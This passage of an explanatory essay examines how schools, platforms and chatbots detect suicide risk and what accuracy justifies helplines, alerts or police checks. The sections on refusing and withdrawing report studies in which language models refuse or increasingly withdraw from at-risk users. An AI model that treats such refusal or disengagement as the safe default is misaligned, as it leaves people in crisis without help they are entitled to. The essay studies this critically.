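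One such district is Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues, including over 200 from homework. Roughly a third were therefore worth attention, compared with 10.7% in the worked example. But the count covers every kind of alert, including suspected nudity in photographs, so precision for suicide risk could be higher or lower. One student said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

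The volume of alerts caused problems from the start. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*, the superintendent and a school board member acknowledged that staff had been unprepared and overwhelmed, and blamed a lack of training. The district later adjusted the software to reduce false alerts.

Alert rates vary greatly between districts. *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reports that Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students in a Vancouver, Washington, district within a year, or about 10% of its enrolment. At the district's arts school, the share was about one in four. The principal's office called in one student there over a short story with a mildly violent scene. Arts school students are probably more likely to write dark fiction, so they would trigger more false alarms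 even if they were no more likely to be at risk.

In Polk County, Florida, by contrast, the school safety programme received nearly 500 alerts over four years in a district of more than 100,000 students. The programme may have seen only the most serious alerts, which would explain part of the difference. Lurye reports that those alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. This figure measures how often the authorities acted, sometimes perhaps on false alarms.

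Supporters of monitoring point to the students it has helped. Officials in Lawrence say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023, but EFF, a digital rights group, objects that the company designed the measure itself. To check such a claim, researchers would need to know what would have happened without the alerts. Like reviews of flagged chats, the published counts provide no estimate of sensitivity.

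The number of false alarms is uncertain when staff settle a case by asking the student. A student who wrote about suicide may tell the principal that it was only a story, and this may be true or may hide the real reason. If staff accept the explanation, they record a false alarm either way.

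## What accuracy would justify each kind of action

The accuracy a service needs depends on what it does after flagging a user. It can accept many more false alarms if it shows flagged users a phone number than if it sends the police to their homes. A short calculation gives the required accuracy, but its inputs are hard to measure.

### The action threshold

Suppose a user has a probability *p* of being a true case. Let *B* be the expected net benefit of acting on a true case, and *C* the harm of acting on a false alarm, in the same units. The expected value of acting is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*. This is positive when

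*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. It is 0.1% when *B* is 1,000 and *C* is 1, and 4.8% if *C* rises to 50. If a false alarm does as much harm as a correct flag does good, the threshold is 50%.

These values are illustrative, and people can reasonably disagree about them. Seyedsalehi and Fazel note that some clinicians are more willing to intervene than others, and that a patient with strong social support may warrant a higher threshold for hospital admission.

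*B* also depends on how well the action works. If it works half as often, *B* falls to 500 and the two thresholds roughly double, to 0.2% and 9.1%. If it leaves suicidal people worse off, *B* is negative and no level of accuracy can justify the action.

Decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, extends this reasoning from one person to a whole population of *N* people. It calculates

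net benefit = true positives / *N* − (false positives / *N*) × *p*ₜ / (1 − *p*ₜ)

Here *p*ₜ is the action threshold, and the last factor equals *C* / *B*. A decision curve plots the result over a range of thresholds, so people with different values can each find the result at their own threshold.

In the earlier worked example, 150 of every 100,000 users were planning suicide, and the classifier flagged 120 of them. The next table gives the net benefit in true cases per 100,000 users, with doing nothing scored as zero.

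| Action threshold | Classifier, 99% specificity | Classifier, 99.9% specificity | Acting on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 119 | 120 | 50 |
| 4.8% | 70 | 115 | −4,843 |
| 20% | −130 | 95 | −24,813 |

At a threshold of 20%, using the less specific classifier is worse than doing nothing. At 0.1%, acting on everyone is better than doing nothing, because the base rate of 0.15% is above the threshold. An action with a threshold that low doesn't require detection, so it can reach people who conceal their intent completely. One example is a permanent link to crisis services in an app's menu.

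A company that lowers its cut-off to catch guarded users should judge the extra flags separately. In the earlier example, about 1% of the flags added by the first reduction were correct, and about 0.3% of those added by the second. Both are above 0.1% but far below 4.8%, so lowering the cut-off can make sense for showing a helpline message but be wrong for alerting somebody's family.

### Which outcome counts as a true case

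The probability and the benefit must refer to the same outcome. Suppose an averted death is worth 1,000,000 units and an action averts 5% of the deaths it could reach. For someone who would otherwise die within the week, *B* is 50,000. In the worked example, 150,000 users were planning suicide and about 192 died that week. Even if all 192 were among the planners, a planner's chance of dying that week would be about 0.13%, so *B* for a planner would be about 64.

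With *C* at 1, the threshold is then 0.002% for predicting death and 1.5% for detecting planning. In the example, the positive predictive values at 99% specificity were 0.015% and 10.7%, each roughly seven times its threshold. A company that used the 10.7% figure but assigned every planner the full benefit for someone about to die would overstate the value of acting almost 800-fold. In practice, *B* for a planner is higher than 64, because help can also relieve distress and prevent non-fatal attempts.

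### Accuracy requirements in primary care

*Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known attempt to calculate thresholds for suicide prediction. The study simulated American adults who had a primary care doctor. Everyone a prediction model flagged received an extra assessment costing $76 and was then offered either a safety plan with follow-up phone calls or a course of cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment.

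The researchers called a programme cost-effective if it cost the health system no more than $150,000 per additional year of life in full health. The accuracy figures below assume a specificity of 95%.

| | Safety planning and calls | Cognitive behavioural therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed reduction in suicide attempts | 17% | 53% |
| Cost of treatment per patient | $96 | $1,088 |
| Sensitivity needed | 17% | 36% |
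| Positive predictive value needed, attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Positive predictive value needed, deaths | 0.07% | 0.2% |

The values for deaths are lower because the model uses an assumed fatality rate of 8.8% for suicide attempts. Under that assumption, if 0.8% of a group attempt suicide, 0.07% die by it. At that level of accuracy, the phone programme would treat about 750 flagged people for each attempt prevented and about 8,500 for each death prevented.

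Other areas of medicine use similarly low thresholds. American guidelines recommend blood thinners for people with an irregular heartbeat once their risk of stroke reaches 0.6 to 2% a year. Ross and colleagues conclude that several existing prediction models are accurate enough to justify pilot programmes.

The results depend heavily on the assumptions. The simulation follows costs and health over patients' remaining lives, but assumes that a treatment reduces risk for only 12 months. If the treatments worked half as well, the required predictive values for attempts would double, to 1.6% and 3.4%. With a stricter limit of $50,000, the phone programme would need a sensitivity of at least 57% instead of 17%. Most of the evidence for the treatments comes from people who sought emergency care, often after an attempt. Ross and colleagues therefore consider large-scale use premature.

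A chatbot company can't simply adopt these thresholds. The simulation counts the money and patients' time that a false alarm wastes, but not the stigma, fear and loss of trust it can cause. It also assumes that 99% of patients accept the phone calls and 90% accept the therapy, whereas a chatbot can usually only suggest that a user seek help. The simulation counts a flag as correct only if the person later attempts suicide or dies by it, so a classifier with a positive predictive value of 10.7% for present planning has not been shown to exceed a threshold of 0.8% for future attempts.

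### Outreach to veterans at high risk

Ross and colleagues had to assume that outreach works, but the US Veterans Health Administration has tried it on a large scale. Since 2017 its REACH VET programme has used an algorithm to identify the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest predicted risk of suicide. A coordinator tells each patient's clinician, who reviews the treatment and contacts the patient.

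*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) compared these patients with others just below the cut-off, and with similar groups from before the programme. The programme was associated with a fall of 5 percentage points in the share of patients with a documented suicide attempt, a rise of 8 points in new safety plans, and fewer psychiatric admissions. The estimate for attempts is fragile, because the fall was only 2 points before adjustment for age and sex, and the groups' trends already differed before the programme could have had an effect.

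The study found no difference in suicide deaths over six months. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) then followed more patients for up to two years in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*. The estimated suicide rate was 18% higher than in the comparison groups after six months, 25% higher after 12 months and 8% lower after 24 months. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the researchers would have needed about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over a year.

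The programme's predictions were accurate enough by Ross and colleagues' standard. About 0.28% of the patients identified died by suicide within six months, above the required 0.07% and 0.2%. But the 95% confidence interval for the 12-month result runs from a 6% reduction in suicides to a 67% increase, which excludes the 17% reduction that Ross and colleagues assumed for phone calls. Since this was not a randomised trial, hidden differences between the groups may have obscured a benefit. Still, the results show why a company can't justify an action only by the accuracy of its flags.

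### Helpline messages and direct questions

A helpline message shown beside a normal reply does very little harm. Its benefit is also limited, because most people who see the number probably don't call it. In 2007 Madelyn Gould and colleagues reported that suicidal callers to eight American crisis centres became less hopeless and less intent on dying during the call, although the study had no comparison group.

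Suppose a call is worth 1,000 units to a suicidal user, but only 2% of those who see the message make one, so *B* is 20. If an unneeded message does 0.1 units of harm, the threshold is 0.5%. In the worked example, ordinary flags easily exceed this, and so do the extra flags from the first reduction in the cut-off, but those from the second reduction do not.

A crisis line message does more harm if it replaces the conversation. A user who has just confided in a chatbot may take a bare phone number as a dismissal, whether they are at risk or were flagged by mistake.

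A direct question is different because the answer also provides evidence for the next decision. Suppose the signs in a conversation suggest a 1% chance that the user is suicidal and, as in the earlier example, half of suicidal users and 2% of others answer yes. A yes raises the probability to about 20%, while a no lowers it to about 0.5%. The service can then offer more help to those who said yes without imposing it on the rest.

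The trials described earlier found no sign that asking about suicide causes suicidal thoughts, so the main downsides of asking are annoyance and a badly timed interruption. These are small enough to justify asking at a probability of around 1%, provided the chatbot can respond well to the answer. For users who hide their intent, a question is probably the best available action, since it gives them another chance to disclose and has few consequences if they do not.

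### Withholding information

A chatbot can withhold dangerous details without estimating anything about the user. The details are equally dangerous whoever asks, and a novelist can usually write without them. Withholding them therefore still works when the model fails to detect that a user is concealing their intent.

There is good evidence that restricting physical access to lethal means saves lives. Vitiello, Roskam and Swanson (2023), in *Balancing the Roles of Clinicians and Police in Separating Firearms from People*, cite studies of laws in Connecticut and Indiana that let the authorities temporarily remove guns from people who appear dangerous. Researchers estimated that every 10 to 20 removals saved one life. Withholding information probably has a smaller effect, since the user can look for it elsewhere.

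The harm grows quickly when a chatbot withholds more than dangerous details. Refusing to discuss suicide at all denies a worried friend the warning signs they need to know, and denies a suicidal person information they may need about what happens in a hospital.

### Refusing and withdrawing

Refusal can harm a suicidal user, even though it can look like the safe choice when a model is unsure. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026) studied a less obvious form of refusal in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*. In their experiment, 43 therapists and trainees played fictional clients in seven-turn conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an openly available model. Each turn revealed one more risk factor, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt. The participants rated 829 replies.

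The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support. But it invited the client to keep talking about the problem in only 14% of its replies, and these invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. When a client mentioned past self-injury, the model was only 16% as likely to invite more discussion on the seventh turn as on the first. Over the same turns, it became more likely to acknowledge the risk.

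Judd and colleagues argue that such a withdrawal could feel like rejection and discourage people from seeking help. They tested only one model with five sequences of risk factors and did not measure how real users would react.

Making a model refuse less does not solve the problem by itself. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight models on more than 3,000 social media posts about suicide or self-harm. An automated judge checked each reply for 29 possible problems, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information. Without special instructions, most models rarely refused to engage, but Phi-4-mini, which refused most often, did so for 21 to 28% of the posts.

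The researchers first gave the models labels describing the suicidal themes or self-harm in each post. The models that had refused most often refused less, but their replies did not improve. On posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, the share of replies with at least one problem rose significantly for four of the eight models and fell significantly for none. Some replies recommended irrelevant support services or escalated unnecessarily.

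Goel and colleagues then altered the internal activity of two models to remove a pattern associated with refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell sharply, but the share of replies with problems rose in five of six comparisons. On the Reddit posts, it rose from 45% to 71% for one model and from 48% to 72% for the other. Both models also became less likely to mention suicide or self-harm explicitly.

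Instructions written with clinicians on how to acknowledge distress, ask about immediate safety and suggest support did help. They significantly reduced problems in 22 of 24 comparisons and made the models that refused most engage more. With both the labels and the instructions, about 2 to 3% of replies to the Reddit posts had a problem, compared with 18 to 64% originally. A language model judged the replies, and the posts were mostly open disclosures, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to users who hide their intent.

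In the action threshold, labels improve *p* and instructions improve *B*. A company that invests only in detection may identify more suicidal users but still respond to them badly.

### Alerts to chosen contacts and parents

An alert to another person can do more good than a helpline message because it doesn't depend on the user making a call. It can also do much more harm. A false alarm can frighten a family or expose private conversations, and even a correct alert can make the crisis worse if it reaches someone who is abusive or who helped cause it.

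If *B* is 1,000 and *C* is 50, the threshold is 4.8%, and the unreviewed flags in the worked example are accurate enough to justify an alert. If *C* is 250 because the home may be unsafe, the threshold rises to 20%, and the company needs human review or a more specific classifier to meet it. OpenAI's Trusted Contact lets adults choose who receives an alert, so they can exclude people who might harm them. That choice should lower *C* and raise *B*.

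Teenagers often have less choice. In July 2026, Meta (2026) began alerting parents who use Instagram's supervision tools when a teenager's conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm. Staff review every flagged chat first. When a teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent, accepting that some alerts will be unnecessary.

Whether alerts on ambiguous chats are justified depends on how ambiguous the chats are. If an ambiguous chat has a 20% chance of being a true case, an alert is justified only if a false alarm does less than a quarter as much harm as a correct alert does good. Meta's announcement gives no accuracy figures and no evidence that the alerts prevent attempts.

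### Police welfare checks

In a welfare check, police or other emergency workers visit someone who may be in danger. Facebook has the longest record of using software to help decide when to request these checks. *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) describes a classifier that examined the text of a post, the comments under it and the time of day. A trained reviewer then read the post and could contact the local authorities if the danger seemed imminent.

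Early versions of Facebook's classifier raised too many false alarms to be useful. Engineers improved it by training it on posts that users had reported but reviewers had judged harmless, such as exaggerated complaints about homework. They also found that friends' comments helped identify serious cases, in which friends tended to ask where the person was. A private conversation with a chatbot contains no such comments.

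Meta, Facebook's parent company, has published how often it acts on suspected suicide risk, but not how often it is right. According to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018), Facebook's software led to 3,500 reports to emergency responders in a year, or about ten a day. In 2025, Meta made more than 19,000 referrals worldwide. The figures may not be comparable, because the earlier one excluded cases that began with a report from another user. Meta is now building a similar system for conversations with Meta AI.

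Meta's *Suicide prevention* page states that welfare checks have saved lives, which is very likely true of some. But *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* notes that there is no public research on the programme's accuracy or effectiveness. Advisory Board (2019) describes a New York Times review of four police reports, which suggested that the programme did not always work as intended, but four reports are too few to estimate a failure rate.

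Vitiello and colleagues found no standardised studies of whether welfare checks in general work, and warn that arriving police can escalate a crisis, sometimes fatally. American law also limits what officers can do. In 2021 the Supreme Court sided with a man whose guns police had taken after his wife requested a check. He had told the officers that he would never kill himself, and a hospital had evaluated him and sent him home the same day. Police may still enter a home without a warrant in an emergency, but Vitiello and colleagues doubt that anyone can predict suicide precisely enough to identify every such emergency.

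If an unnecessary police visit does half as much harm as a justified one does good, more than 33% of visits must be justified for them to do more good than harm overall. In the worked example, the classifier with 99.9% specificity exceeds this threshold, since 54.6% of its flags for present planning are correct. But someone who is planning suicide may not be in immediate danger, and sending police in response to each of the about 220,000 flags a week would mean more than ten times as many visits each week as Meta requested in a year.

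For police visits, the relevant probability is that of an attempt within hours, which is much lower. In the example, only about one in 650 flags for death within the week was correct. If visits prevented half of the correctly flagged deaths, the police would make about 1,300 visits for each life saved. A company can avoid this by acting only when a user clearly describes an attempt that is under way or about to begin, but that rule excludes nearly everyone who conceals their intent.

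### How alerts could reduce disclosure

The calculation so far treats each user separately, but people may write differently once they know that a chatbot may alert someone. Fear of the consequences is already a common reason people hide suicidal thoughts from therapists.

Earlier, 40% of suicidal users disclosed their thoughts, and the classifier caught 95% of open cases and 5% of hidden ones, for an overall sensitivity of 41%. Suppose that news of the alerts reduces the share who disclose to 25%. Overall sensitivity is then

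0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 27.5%

Among 1,000 suicidal users, the system now detects 275 instead of 410. To make up the loss, either the system would have to catch 23% of hidden cases instead of 5%, or the alerts would have to help each detected person about 1.5 times as much as the gentler response they replaced. The users who stop disclosing also lose whatever they gained from talking openly, even if no alert would have followed.

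The opposing argument is that users object mainly to secret or unpredictable consequences. Trusted Contact avoids both because users choose the recipient and are warned before it alerts that person. Someone who agreed to this when they were well may find it reassuring during a crisis. If clear rules raised the share of users who disclose from 40% to 45%, overall sensitivity would rise to 45.5%.

Both effects are plausible, because users who choose a contact may be reassured, while others may hear only that ChatGPT reports people. The fall to 25% is hypothetical, and nobody has published a measurement of the real change. A company could estimate it by varying how it explains its alerts and comparing how often users disclose suicidal thoughts. Keeping alerts secret would avoid the problem only until the first alert became public, and would probably damage trust more in the end.

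### Detection and response in Raine v. OpenAI

A lawsuit against OpenAI raises the question of what a company should do with the flags it already has. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued the company that August.

According to a complaint against OpenAI by the parents of a teen who died by suicide, he mentioned suicide 213 times. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's systems identified 377 messages with self-harm content. Tech Policy Press adds that 181 of them allegedly scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the parents allege OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or sent them for human review but never did.

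In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that a full reading of the chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death. It also said that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it.

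The two accounts differ on responsibility, but both imply that OpenAI's software repeatedly detected a risk. If the allegations are accurate, the main failure came after detection. Detection may also have failed, since Courthouse News reports an allegation that the last image he sent received a self-harm score of 0%.

A score of 90% presumably measures confidence that a message contains self-harm content, not the chance that its author will attempt suicide. But hundreds of flags on one teenager's account are much stronger evidence than a single flag, and the threshold for human review would have been low because review does little harm.

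The plaintiffs also ask the court to make ChatGPT end conversations automatically when users discuss methods of suicide or self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). This would stop the chatbot from supplying dangerous details, but it would also cut off a person in crisis, which resembles the withdrawal that Judd and colleagues warn about. The model could avoid cutting the person off by refusing to give the details while continuing to talk, if it could do so reliably.

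The same questions may arise in other courts. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### What California's SB 243 requires

California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026, requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, but sets no standard of accuracy for identifying those users. Operators may offer a companion chatbot only if they have a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include the referrals, and operators must publish its details. People harmed by a violation can sue for damages.

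From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation and state how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. They must measure suicidal ideation using "evidence-based methods", but the law doesn't specify a minimum sensitivity, a maximum false alarm rate or a particular test.

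A referral is one of the least harmful actions, so a law can reasonably require it even when detection is imprecise. The duty to refer applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, so it is unclear how far it covers users who disguise them, and it does not cover those who stay silent. The number of referrals also does not measure how well detection works, because a service could report a high number either by recognising many suicidal users or by showing the referral message indiscriminately, for example to everyone who writes a sad story.
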